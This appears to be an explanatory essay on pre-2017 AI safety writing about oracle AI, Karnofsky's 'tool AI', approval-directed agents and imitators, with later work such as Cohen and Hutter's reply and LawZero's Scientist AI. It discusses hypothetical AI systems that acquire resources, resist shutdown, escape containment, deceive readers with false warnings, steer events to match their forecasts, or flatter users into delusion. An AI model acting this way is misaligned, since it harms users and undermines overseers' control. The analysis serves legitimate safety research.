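# AI safety writing before 2017 that partly anticipated predictive and imitative AI

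## Background: agents, predictors and imitators before 2017

AI safety is the study of how advanced AI systems might cause serious harm and how to build them so that they don't. Before 2017 few people wrote about it, and most of them pictured advanced AI as an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions by how well it expects their effects on the world to serve a goal. Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, summarised an argument he had heard: there is some chance that within 20 to 100 years someone will build a machine vastly more intelligent than humans. On this argument, the machine will likely have a utility function, a formal statement of its goal, and will be powerful enough to reshape the world to suit it, so it is crucial that the function fits what humans want. Karnofsky complained that the papers people recommended to him simply assumed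 that the machine would have a utility function. Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student in learning theory, also wrote in *Approval directed agents*, a post on Arbital, that most thinking about AI safety had focused on goal-directed machines.

A smaller body of writing instead described systems that answer questions, display plans, predict what a person would approve of, or imitate a person. Developers now make the leading AI systems by training them to predict human text and then to produce answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. At first glance, these systems resemble the ones in that smaller body of writing more than they resemble an agent with a utility function. It is harder to say how far the resemblance goes, and why that writing had so little effect on the field's plans.

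### Agents, predictors and imitators

A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. An agent with a utility function estimates how likely each outcome is after each action it could take. It then takes the action a with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of P(o | a) × U(o) over all outcomes o. Suppose a program drives a courier's van, with utility 10 for a parcel that arrives on time and 0 for a late one. The motorway gives a 70% chance of arriving on time and the back road 90%, so their expected utilities are 7 and 9, and the program takes the back road. If it could also raise the chance to 99% by tampering with the city's traffic lights, it would, because nothing in the utility function counts against tampering. Much of the early worry about AI concerned this kind of behaviour on a larger scale.

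The word "agent" has to mean a system that internally compares consequences and acts on that comparison. Behaviour that fits a utility function is not enough, because, as Karnofsky noted, an observer can fit some utility function to any set of actions, including those of a program that plans driving routes.

A predictive model assigns probabilities to data it has not yet seen. It is commonly scored by the logarithm of one over the probability it gave to what happened. If a weather model gives an 80% chance of rain tomorrow, its penalty in base 2 is about 0.32 if it rains and 2.32 if it stays dry. Over many days, the penalty is lowest for a model whose probabilities match the real frequencies. The score does not depend on whether anyone wants rain, which is a large part of why predictors looked safer than agents to some writers. In March 2012, Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity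 Institute, published a taxonomy of question-answering AIs, working from an older draft by Daniel Dewey. According to the summary in GreaterWrong's *Oracle AI*, it included the "Predictor", which takes a body of data and returns a probability distribution over possible future data.

Imitation learning trains a system to produce the outputs that a demonstrator, usually a human, would produce. To build a driving system this way, developers record what drivers see and how they steer, train a model to give high probability to the drivers' actual responses, and then let the model drive by sampling from its predictions. An imitator can therefore be little more than a model that predicts what a person would do, with its predictions used to control the vehicle. It copies the drivers' habits as well as their skill. If they brake at an amber light nine times in ten, a good imitator does too, whereas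 the courier program in the same van would brake or drive through depending on which got the parcel there sooner.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator. The system tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. A program can learn a bat-and-ball video game this way, starting with random movements and receiving one point whenever the opponent misses. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) gives the standard objective for language models, which is to maximise the average reward r(o) over questions q drawn from a training set and outputs o drawn from the model's own distribution given q. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the method, notes that training cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. A system trained on a reward does not necessarily have that reward as its goal. The reward selects among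 behaviours, and the resulting system may or may not compare consequences the way the courier program does.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a predictive model of text. It assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) based on all the tokens before it. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually appear in a document gives a probability for the whole document. Developers start with random parameters and feed in large collections of text, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. They adjust the parameters to lower the same kind of penalty as in the weather example. This is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The text includes software code, mathematics, prose in many languages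 and synthetic text, which came from other models according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5 system card*.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why learning to predict the next word produces useful abilities. One example is a document that contains the question "What is 347 × 28?" and the beginning of a worked solution. A model that can multiply can put nearly all its probability on 9,716, while one that has learned only that digits tend to come next must spread its probability over thousands of numbers. The other example is a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue it well, a model has to represent what each of them wants and knows. Training develops both arithmetic and an understanding of human motives because they reduce the model's prediction error.

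Pretraining produces a base model. *What Broke & Why* says that a base model can do almost nothing on command, which seems slightly overstated. Marks and colleagues describe an earlier method in which researchers placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before a new request, and the base model continued the pattern. The model was still only predicting text, but the samples had made a helpful reply the most likely continuation.

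Developers today go further and change the model itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual three steps. First, the model learns to imitate good answers that people have written. Next, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. In the common version, each answer gets a score r, and the predicted chance that people prefer A to B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so a lead of one point corresponds to about 73%. Finally, reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to give answers with high predicted scores. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, and in production they repeat the cycle with fresh comparisons. Training against a learned prediction of human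 preferences is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 mentions paid workers, hired through outside platforms, who select preferred answers.

Reward can now come from sources other than human preference. In mathematics and programming, a simple rule or a test can often check the answer, and developers train the model on the result. *What Broke & Why* reports that for reasoning, and for tasks where the model acts over many steps, developers often skip preference tuning, though they usually start from a model already trained to follow instructions. A current assistant has therefore been trained by prediction, imitation and reinforcement learning, and the older texts are more relevant to some of these than to others.

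### Who was writing, and where

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit, in 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on 30 January 2013. Singularity University had acquired its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and the institute had agreed to change its name to avoid confusion (MIRI, 2013). In the same announcement, the institute described a shift towards technical research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024. He suggested the name "oracle AI" for a system that only answers questions, and worked on the idea with his colleagues Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg.

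GiveWell came to AI safety as a possible donor. According to Open Philanthropy's own history, GiveWell set up GiveWell Labs in 2011, in partnership with the foundation Good Ventures, to look at causes of any kind, and the partnership took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014. The project became independent of GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025, and it dates its support for AI safety to 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

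Christiano moved between these groups. In November 2012, while at the University of California, Berkeley, he was one of four participants in a workshop on logic and probability, alongside Yudkowsky (MIRI, 2013). From 2014, he set out his own proposals on a personal blog. According to a podcast introduction by Filan (2021), he received his doctorate in 2017 and then worked at OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team. He was also affiliated with the Future of Humanity Institute.

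In October 2013 Karnofsky brought Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser together with two sceptical scientists, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who is now chief executive of Anthropic. In the transcript, published by Open Philanthropy as *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky made a distinction close to the one between predictors and agents. He was fairly relaxed about components that only form beliefs, including the statistical machine learning then in use. He was more nervous about components that produce policies directly, especially where they governed how a system modifies itself. He added that the algorithms of the time would worry him much more if they ran on a computer the size of the moon.

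Most of the texts first appeared online, outside journals. Longterm Wiki dates the founding of the discussion forum LessWrong to 2009. The earliest text here predates it and appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog that Yudkowsky shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Karnofsky posted his 2012 critique only on LessWrong, where he expected everyone interested to see it, and not on GiveWell's blog. According to Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*, it became the site's most upvoted article up to that time. Arbital, which holds copies of many of Christiano's posts, was a website for explanations, primarily about AI safety, that Yudkowsky and the programmer Alexei Andreev started in January 2015. According to Andreev's *Arbital postmortem*, the project had a private version for MIRI at the end of that year, turned to mathematics in 2016 to reach a wider public, and was in trouble by early 2017, when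 hardly anyone besides Yudkowsky had used it seriously.

### The texts in order

- August 2008: Yudkowsky, in "Dreams of Friendliness", argues that a machine built only to answer questions would still be an agent. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom give oracle AI its longest treatment in a paper of 2012.
- May 2012: Karnofsky proposes "tool AI", which computes and displays options for a person and does not act on them. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky reply within months.
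- December 2014: Christiano describes approval-directed agents, which take the action a human overseer would rate highest after long consideration.
- 2015 and 2016: Christiano widens this to "act-based" agents, some of which imitate a person, and looks for ways to carry imitation beyond the person's own ability.
- 2015 and 2016: MIRI researchers study imitators of humans and quantilizers, systems that sample from the better part of a trusted range of actions and do not take the single best one.
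- 2016: Christiano argues that even an ideal predictor could turn out hostile.
- November 2017: Armstrong's paper on counterfactual oracles proposes to reward an oracle only on occasions when nobody reads its answer.

The 2017 paper falls outside the period "before 2017", but its forerunners fall within it. Armstrong posted "An Oracle standard trick" in June 2015 and "Three Oracle designs" in July 2016, and both appear in the GreaterWrong index of writing on oracles. All of these texts, including the 2017 paper, came before OpenAI released its first GPT language model in June 2018.

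### Five questions for judging anticipation

Almost any text about a talking machine can look prophetic in hindsight, so it helps to decide in advance what counts as anticipating language models. Language models differ from the agents in the older literature in five ways, and each difference can be used to test a text. The same text may do well on some of these tests and badly on others.

1. Does ability come from prediction? A language model can multiply because multiplication helps it predict text. A chess program that grows strong by playing against itself gets its strength from search and reward, even if it contains a predictor somewhere.

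2. Is the data human-made, above all text? A predictor could equally well work on telescope images or share prices. The source of the data may shape how a system reasons as well as what it knows. In Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* the company expects its model to reason in human concepts by default, because of the part that human text plays in its training.

3. Is the output a human-like answer or act? A paragraph or a keystroke that a person might have produced counts. A table of ten thousand plans with a score beside each does not, however useful it may be.

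4. Does the system lack a long-term goal by construction? Christiano has a helpful example in Arbital's *Act based agents*. Someone choosing a chess move can have preferences about the move itself (castling looks best), about its consequences (keeping the bishop), about winning the game, about the respect that a win would bring, or about living a fulfilling life. A system at the narrow end of this range judges the move and looks no further. Christiano admitted that he could not say exactly which difference along the range matters. "By construction" means that the design or the training objective contains no distant goal. An agent that has such a goal and sits behind locked doors does not qualify. Nor does the phrase settle what a trained network turns out to be like inside, which Marks and colleagues still treat as open for today's models.

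5. Is it general? A route planner predicts journey times and shows a person the options, but it can do nothing else. The question is whether the author had in mind one system that could take on a legal query, a recipe and a faulty program without a redesign for each.

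## Oracle AI: a superintelligence that only answers questions

The simplest proposal for avoiding a dangerous agent is to build a machine that only answers questions. People kept suggesting this to Yudkowsky, often adding that such a machine would need no goals, so nobody would have to work out which goals were safe. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) replied that a machine able to answer hard questions would have to pursue goals just to think. Later writers on oracle AI mostly either accepted this argument or looked for a way around it.

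### Why an answerer might need goals

The argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Good answers are rare. Of all the ways to fill a computer's memory, almost none amounts to a superintelligent answer to a hard question.
2. To find one, the system has to make choices. It chooses which information to acquire, how to condense it, which problem-solving strategy to try and which of the possible responses to give. Yudkowsky also assumed that it would rewrite its own code until it was intelligent enough.
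3. Something has to steer these choices towards a good answer. People can quibble about whether to call this a goal, but the pressure towards a narrow target must be there, and it must be very strong.
4. A goal of answering questions leads to subgoals, such as better code and more information.
5. A very powerful system with these aims, and without human values, is dangerous even if it only "wants" to answer questions. A badly designed oracle might fill the universe with tiny users who ask tiny questions, because those are quick to answer.

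Yudkowsky thought people overlook all this because answering a question rarely feels like pursuing a goal. Someone who glances at a watch and says "7:30" doesn't notice having one. But the reply depended on the speaker wanting to answer, having bought a watch that somebody designed, and having learned as an infant how to turn their head.

Yudkowsky pointed out that no physical machine can comply with the natural fix, which is to forbid every effect on the world except the answers. A spinning hard drive pulls very slightly on everything around it, and in a chaotic world tiny disturbances grow. If the designers assign infinite negative utility to any outside effect, every available action scores minus infinity and the utility function can no longer rank them. He thought that building an oracle that behaves as its designers imagine is a hard safety problem in its own right, without claiming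 that it was impossible. In the comments he added that it would save none of the theoretical work. Bostrom thought the idea might be important, though, so Yudkowsky went back to it every year or so and asked himself how much it would improve safety.

### Would the inner goal-seeker look outside?

Seventeen years later, Cohen and Hutter (2025) answered the argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, published in *AI Magazine*, applying it to a system that imitates people by predicting what they would do. Suppose that very good prediction requires a component that decides what to think about, which they call the subagent, and that its goal is to predict accurately. According to the argument they want to rebut, the subagent realises that control over humanity would give it more resources for accurate prediction, and it seeks that control.

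Cohen and Hutter first object that seizing control makes most sense for long-term goals, whereas the next prediction is a very short-term one. In a comment under the 2008 post, a reader imagined an oracle whose utility depended on how many correct predictions it had made to date. That oracle would have reason to prevent a shutdown, which would end the count, but an oracle whose goal extended no further than its current answer would not.

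Their main reply concerns what the subagent would believe about the effects of its own actions. Suppose the system predicts what a translator will type next, and the subagent can use the next burst of computation to work on grammar or on the translator's habits. It needs a model of what each choice will do. In what Cohen and Hutter call Model N, the choice affects only the computation and, through it, the accuracy of the prediction. In Model M, the choice also changes the state of a physical computer on Earth, and may affect people through it. Both models can contain a detailed picture of the world, since predicting a translator requires one, but only in Model M can the subagent's choices change that world.

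The subagent's experience fits both models equally well. Because engineers build computers to keep calculations from affecting their surroundings, none of the subagent's past choices has visibly affected anything outside the computer before the prediction came out. Model N is simpler, so a subagent that prefers simple explanations should favour it. The subagent then has no reason to look for ways to influence the outside world, since as far as it can tell none exist.

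Cohen and Hutter argue that Model M requires extra complexity even if a good model of the Earth already includes the computer on which the predictor runs. Such a model, they say, contains only what the subagent actually does. To choose, the subagent must also work out what would happen if it did something else. This takes an additional rule connecting each imagined choice to the state of one particular machine, and they count that rule as extra complexity.

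Cohen and Hutter grant Yudkowsky his inner goal-seeker for the sake of argument. They dispute whether pursuing an accurate answer would lead it to act on the outside world, which depends on what it has experienced. The past choices of a predictor trained on a fixed archive of human behaviour seem to have had no visible outside effects. That doesn't seem true of the oracle in Yudkowsky's post, which gathers its own information and repeatedly rewrites its own code. It would need something like Model M just to explain its own past. So Yudkowsky's argument looks strong for the machine he had in mind and much weaker for a predictor that learns from an archive. An assistant that searches the web, runs programs and receives further training on the results is closer to Yudkowsky's case.

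The simplicity comparison is probably the weakest part of the reply. Cohen and Hutter describe two models and argue that one is shorter, but they do not test which one a trained network would learn.

### The forecasting oracle

One reader of the 2008 post came closer than Yudkowsky did to anticipating language models. The reader thought that an oracle that predicts its next sense data from its past sense data would probably arrive before one that answers questions, and warned that putting a question to such a forecaster would not be trivial. This is close to what happened, since base language models came first and researchers had to use sample conversations to get answers from them. But the reader did not suggest using human writing as the data.

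Another commenter, Shane, described a passive oracle in more detail. It would take in information and combine it into one enormous probability distribution. People would query it by inspecting the distribution, for instance to find the probability of one future event given another. Shane compared it to a very fancy version of GZIP, a file compression program. The comparison works because compression and prediction are nearly the same task. The number of bits an ideal compressor uses to encode a piece of data equals the logarithmic penalty from the background section.

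A commenter named Vladimir objected that assembling accurate beliefs is a goal like any other and leads to the usual subgoal of acquiring resources. Shane answered that the program takes in data, updates its distribution and halts. He thought the danger came from the people around it, who might notice that small changes letting it collect its own data would improve its predictions. Before long, it would no longer be passive.

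Yudkowsky would not rule out such a device, but he had a further worry that applies even if a system can answer questions without having goals. To describe its surroundings, a superintelligent predictor would have to infer arbitrary programs and run them. If someone asked it what a typical unfriendly AI would do, one of the programs it ran might be an unfriendly AI, which could escape through a flaw in the design or produce text that manipulates its readers. This worry applies to language models more easily than his main argument does, since they learn by predicting the words of people who have goals.

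### *Thinking Inside the Box*

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom asked how people might build, question and control an oracle, though they did not expect it to be free of goals. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

They considered three routes to an oracle. Programmers might code it directly. They might write a simpler "seed" program that improves itself until it far surpasses them. Or they might use directed evolution, generating many variants of a program, keeping the best performers and repeating the process. None of these routes involves a system getting its knowledge by predicting what people write. Directed evolution is the closest to how a language model is trained, because in both cases a score selects the result, and nobody writes or necessarily understands the resulting program.

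Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom pictured the finished machine as an intelligence module, which works out how to achieve goals, and a utility function, which sets those goals. The owner of the courier van from the background section could change its utility function to reward undamaged parcels instead of on-time delivery, and keep the same planning program. This division gives designers an obvious way to change the machine's goals. A language model has no separate utility function, and its knowledge and habits sit in the same parameters, so training meant to change one may disturb the other.

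Accuracy is hard to define as a goal for an oracle. The three treated it as an "AI-complete" problem, meaning one that takes general, human-level intelligence to solve. Suppose a health minister asks what a new drug will do. A complete answer would cover the fate of every patient, so the oracle has to leave nearly everything out. It could say truthfully that some people will recover, which is useless, or give the correct number of recoveries but omit a rise in strokes, which is misleading. To tell a good summary from a bad one, the oracle has to know what the minister cares about, but designers had hoped that an oracle would let them avoid specifying human values.

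Yes-or-no questions avoid some of this trouble, because the oracle can reply with a probability. Once people know the outcome, they can score the reply by a fixed rule, such as the logarithmic penalty, without judging its wording. But people have to think of the right question themselves, and the oracle won't mention strokes if nobody asks about them.

The 2012 paper also distinguishes predictions from problems. "Will the dam hold through the winter?" asks for a prediction, which anyone can check in spring. "How can we make the dam hold?" poses a problem that many plans might solve, some with side effects the engineers never thought to rule out. People ask language models both kinds of question and seldom distinguish between them.

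In 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom advised against long, open conversations with an oracle, since each exchange gives it another chance to learn how its questioners think and to influence them. Developers later made open conversation their main product. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), an article in a Canadian magazine, clinicians have begun to document cases in which flattering chatbots push vulnerable users into delusion. The 2012 paper was concerned with a superintelligence that manipulates people for its own ends, whereas flattery can come simply from training on what users like. Still, short and narrow questions would have limited both problems. Much of the paper's other advice concerns containment, such as physically isolating the machine and resetting it between questions.

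### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) divides possible systems into oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world, possibly for a very long time. A tool is software that does what its programmers designed it to do and pursues no goal of its own. If a city wanted protection from floods, an oracle would answer questions about which streets the river will reach, and a genie would build a levee on request. A sovereign would manage the river indefinitely by its own judgment. A tool would be something like a far more capable version of today's flood-simulation software.

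Bostrom thought that oracles, genies and sovereigns would ultimately make much the same things possible. He saw them more as different approaches to keeping control, since each allows different precautions. A commenter under Yudkowsky's 2008 post had already imagined how easily one could turn into another if people run programs that an oracle writes, since this lets the oracle act. In the commenter's example, someone asks an oracle how to harvest grain more efficiently, and it replies that they should build a robot and that it will finish the robot's program in thirty seconds.

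Bostrom also doubted that calling a system a tool makes it safe, because a powerful search can find solutions that its users never thought to exclude. In an experiment he describes, researchers had an evolutionary algorithm design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal, without a component that seemed indispensable. The winning circuit used its own wiring as an aerial and picked up signals from nearby computers. Karnofsky's earlier proposal of tool AI had raised the same issue, and the dispute over that proposal was partly about how such a search would work.

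A language model can fit more than one of these categories. It resembles an oracle in a chat window, but can carry out commands as a genie would once a developer connects it to a browser and a programming environment. Bostrom's division therefore describes how people use a system better than it describes the system itself.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a new form of oracle called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without acting in it. Its lead author, Yoshua Bengio, is a pioneer of modern AI, and its second author is the Michael Cohen who answered Yudkowsky. Scientist AI would combine a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both would keep explicit track of uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues want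 to use it to help human scientists, to check the actions that AI agents propose, and to help researchers build more intelligent AI safely.

Like a language model, Scientist AI would learn largely from human text and answer questions on any subject. But a language model learns how likely people are to write a sentence, while Scientist AI is meant to learn how likely the sentence is to be true. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user enters the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the system returns a probability of 0.05.

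LawZero wants to label direct measurements, program outputs and proven mathematical results in the training data as facts, and nearly everything else as a record that somebody said something, with the source and date. If a blogger writes that a vaccine causes an illness, the system learns for certain only that the blogger wrote it. It treats the truth of the claim as unknown and estimates its probability by looking for the theory that best explains all the records together. A plain language model trained on the same post would learn to write similar posts.

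Bengio and colleagues deliberately avoid imitation because they fear that a system trained to write like people will pick up human drives such as self-preservation. They also fear that even ordinary human flaws could be dangerous in a system that runs many copies of itself and exchanges information very quickly. Their position is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's, despite a slight tension with the title of Cohen and Hutter's paper. Cohen and Hutter argue that a faithful imitator would very likely not cause human extinction, whereas Bengio and colleagues also worry about lesser harms and about systems that combine human motives with superhuman abilities.

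A year later, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) made the formal safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They describe earlier work on oracles, including the 2012 paper, as attempts to contain a fully formed superintelligence. They would instead control the training so that the system is very unlikely to develop preferences. Their central requirement, "consequence-invariance", is that nothing in training may favour a predictor because of what happens after people receive its predictions. Developers train on a fixed dataset and may not choose between two versions by how accurate each was in use, because a version could score well by influencing events to match its forecasts. LawZero compares such influence to a footballer predicting that Brazil will lose and then throwing the game.

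Bengio and colleagues answer Yudkowsky differently from Cohen and Hutter, who argued about what an inner goal-seeker would believe. Bengio and colleagues argue that training gives no advantage to a predictor that steers events, and that such predictors are too rare to turn up by accident. To express this as an inequality, they sort all possible predictors into groups that do about equally well on the training objective. If R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share, then the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. For example, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any group, and training multiplies that share by at most a thousand, the probability is at most one in a million.

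The inequality follows almost directly from how they define C and R, so the argument depends on whether both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they should be, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and nothing in training encourages those errors. But they have not measured either number, and C could be large if doing well in training happened to be linked to being dangerous.

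LawZero also adds a check at the moment of use. Suppose a user asks how likely a certain procedure is to yield a deadly toxin, and the predictor estimates 55%. Before releasing that number, the surrounding program uses the predictor to estimate the probability of serious harm if the user sees it and if the user doesn't. In LawZero's example, the probability of harm if the user sees the number is 30%, which is far too high, so the program returns a "no prediction" marker instead. The check compares the logarithms of the odds. If the risk without an answer were 1%, releasing the number would raise the odds of harm from 1:99 to 3:7, about 42-fold.

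The safety argument has limits that its proponents acknowledge. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. The argument covers hidden goals in the predictor, but not deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or the safety of agents that people build on top of it. The last gap is serious because such an agent would be easy to build. As Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025, someone could ask the system how to achieve a goal, follow its answer, report the result and ask again. Shane's 2008 passive oracle had the same weakness.

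By late 2026 Scientist AI was still mostly a design. The safety paper lists requirements for relabelling text but gives no finished algorithm. An experimental paper on LawZero's *Research* page reports that existing models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families can detect when researchers have disturbed their internal activations. Money is less of an obstacle than it was for the earlier oracle proposals. LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic donors, and LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million. According to Be Giant, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's action would cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high.

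## The 2012 dispute over tool AI

In May 2012 Karnofsky proposed a kind of machine, which he called a tool, that he thought would avoid the problems of oracles. He did so in a LessWrong post explaining why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute, which people had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate. His first objection was that a powerful agent would be extremely dangerous even with a goal its designers believed safe. He put the chance of disaster above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the safety argument. His second objection was that the institute had overlooked tools, which he considered safer. Muehlhauser read a draft of the post and conceded that the institute had not clearly answered the second objection in writing, though he seems to have thought it mistaken.

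### Google Maps as the model

Google Maps scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. Karnofsky pointed out that the program gains nothing by tricking the driver. He thought nearly all software worked this way or easily could. IBM's Watson program, for example, spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as well have displayed its top candidates with a score beside each.

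Karnofsky expressed the difference between a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions. Both start by calculating which action A would maximise a parameter P, given a fixed body of data D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool displays A with its likely consequences and some high-scoring alternatives. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step after it, they can make the system display A instead of carrying it out. Karnofsky suspected, without much confidence, that any intelligent system must consider and score actions before taking one, which would make the separation possible in general.

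Karnofsky distinguished a tool from two versions of oracle AI. In one, people confine a hostile agent and force it to answer questions. In the other, designers give an agent the goal of answering helpfully, which he considered about as hard as making any other agent safe. He thought a tool might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would have no motive to deceive anyone. The closest idea he had found was in the comments under Yudkowsky's 2008 post. A commenter named Shane had compared a passive oracle to a compression program there, and Karnofsky identified him as Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind.

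*Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a post that reproduced the objection for separate discussion, includes his answers to three common replies:

- Some people expected advanced AI to come from a program that rewrites its own code, and thought this would inevitably produce an agent. Karnofsky answered that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and come out as a better tool.
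- Others said that a tool would need to collect data, which is already a way of acting. He answered that it would treat its data as fixed. If more data would help, it could display a request and the reasons for it.
- Others expected somebody to build an agent anyway, to gain power before their rivals. Karnofsky did not rule this out, but he doubted that anyone so reckless would slow down to apply the institute's safety theory.

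In hindsight, the last answer is the weakest. Karnofsky pictured a programmer who ignores conventional wisdom out of greed, and he left out ordinary companies that sell agents because customers find them convenient.

### The program in the Tallinn emails

Karnofsky had worked out the idea a year earlier with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute. Their published exchange, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), opens with a phone call that Amodei joined. Amodei thought "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were such vague concepts that they might not apply at all to whatever people eventually built. In an email of 18 May, Karnofsky wrote out a "Google Maps AGI" as a few lines of code. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine at least as capable as people across the board.)

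Suppose a head teacher asks this program how to cut the school's heating bill without leaving pupils cold.

1. The program reads the request and constructs a utility function from it. Karnofsky assumed that it would understand the request about as well as a person would. Here, a plan scores higher for a lower bill and loses points for cold classrooms.
2. It starts working through a fixed list of all possible actions, such as fitting a heat pump, insulating the roof or closing on Fridays.
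3. For each action, a prediction function takes the action and a fixed dataset, and returns the outcome.
4. The utility function gives that outcome a score.
5. If the score is the highest so far, the program stores it along with the action.
6. At the end of the list, the program reports the winning action. The report breaks the plan into parts and shows what to expect at different times and under different assumptions.

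The program finds the action a that maximises U(f(a, D)), where D is the data, f the prediction function and U the utility function. The courier program from the background section does almost the same calculation, but it weights several possible outcomes by their probabilities, while f returns only one. So the tool contains a utility function, although Karnofsky's 2012 post says a tool has no "driving" utility function. I think these claims are compatible, because the program builds the function for a single request, uses it to rank a list and then stops.

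Displaying a plan helps only if the user can see what is wrong with it. One reader of the objection imagined someone asking the program for peace on earth and pressing Enter to accept its best plan, which left no people alive two years later.

### The prediction function

Karnofsky thought the prediction function was the only part that had to exceed what people and computers could already do. He described it as a human-quality method for turning data into predictions, running on better hardware and over more data than any person could process. Of the ideas in the debate, this one most resembles a pretrained model, since both are general predictors that draw on a huge, fixed body of data and neither needs a goal in the outside world to make a prediction.

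They differ in where the predictor comes from. Karnofsky expected scientists to discover how people make predictions and then program that method. He compared this with arithmetic, where computers overtook people almost as soon as programmers could specify the procedure. He doubted that a program could learn general intelligence by trial and error, since it would need a perfect simulation of the whole world to practise in. Neither man mentioned that text could supply an enormous number of small prediction exercises with known answers, which is how language models later got around this problem. A model can learn from these exercises without anybody understanding the method it ends up with. When Tallinn first restated Karnofsky's idea, he even took it to exclude unsupervised learning, which is learning from unlabelled data. Developers usually classify pretraining as unsupervised learning or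 something close to it.

Karnofsky's function also differs from a base language model in what it predicts. It takes a proposed action and returns the consequences. A base language model, given a question about heat pumps, returns what somebody would be likely to write next, and what people write about an action can differ a lot from its consequences.

Tallinn worried about what might happen inside the function. He asked what would stop the system from taking over more hardware to work on an extremely hard question. He called the function a rug with all the potential problems swept under it. Karnofsky replied that it was simply a calculation, and that people also predict the results of an action without performing it. They were repeating, in different words, the argument about whether a good predictor needs goals.

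Tallinn also described how easily someone could turn the tool into an agent by writing a simple "master" program that repeatedly queries the predictor for the best next step towards some goal and carries it out. In his example, the goal was to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and the steps were data packets to send over the internet. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably be easy. He had already called the tool enormously dangerous because it would help its users get whatever they wanted, and he worried more about a person using it to seize power than about such a program running out of control.

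Tallinn and Karnofsky still disagreed widely at the end. Tallinn put the probability that the first AGI would be a tool of this kind, have no harmful side effects and never help create another kind of AGI at below 10%, and probably below 1%. Karnofsky said this scenario was not quite his position. He thought most routes to AGI went through such a tool, but that it was even more likely that narrower programs would make the institute's work obsolete first.

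A reader of the 2012 objection found a further ambiguity in the function. It could predict the result of people carrying out an action, or the result of the program outputting that action. In the school example, fitting a heat pump lowers the bill, but displaying "fit a heat pump" may achieve nothing, because the head teacher might shelve the plan. A false warning that the boiler is about to explode could score better, since it would get the old boiler replaced. A program that scored the results of its outputs would therefore choose them for their effect on the reader. Karnofsky clearly meant the function to predict what happens when people carry out the plan, but his code doesn't guarantee this.

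### Yudkowsky's reply

In June 2012, Yudkowsky examined the same lines of code in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, with help from Muehlhauser and the researcher Carl Shulman. He counted four components that he called "magical", meaning that nobody had yet explained how they worked. The program had to understand what the user wanted, predict consequences, find a good plan without checking every possible one, and explain that plan to the user.

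Karnofsky's code avoids the planning problem by checking every action, which would take too much computation even for a route planner. Yudkowsky said he would start with a standard method called A*, which at each step extends the partial route with the lowest g + h, where g is the travel time so far and h is an estimate of the time remaining. If h never overestimates, A* finds the fastest route. A version that runs faster multiplies h by a number w greater than 1, and guarantees only that the route takes at most w times as long as the fastest one. With w = 1.2 and a best possible journey of 50 minutes, the program might return one of 60 minutes. The details of the search determine which of the acceptable routes it returns. For open-ended problems, Yudkowsky expected the answer to be much further from the best one, so a plan would reflect which plans the search can easily generate as well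 as what the user wants.

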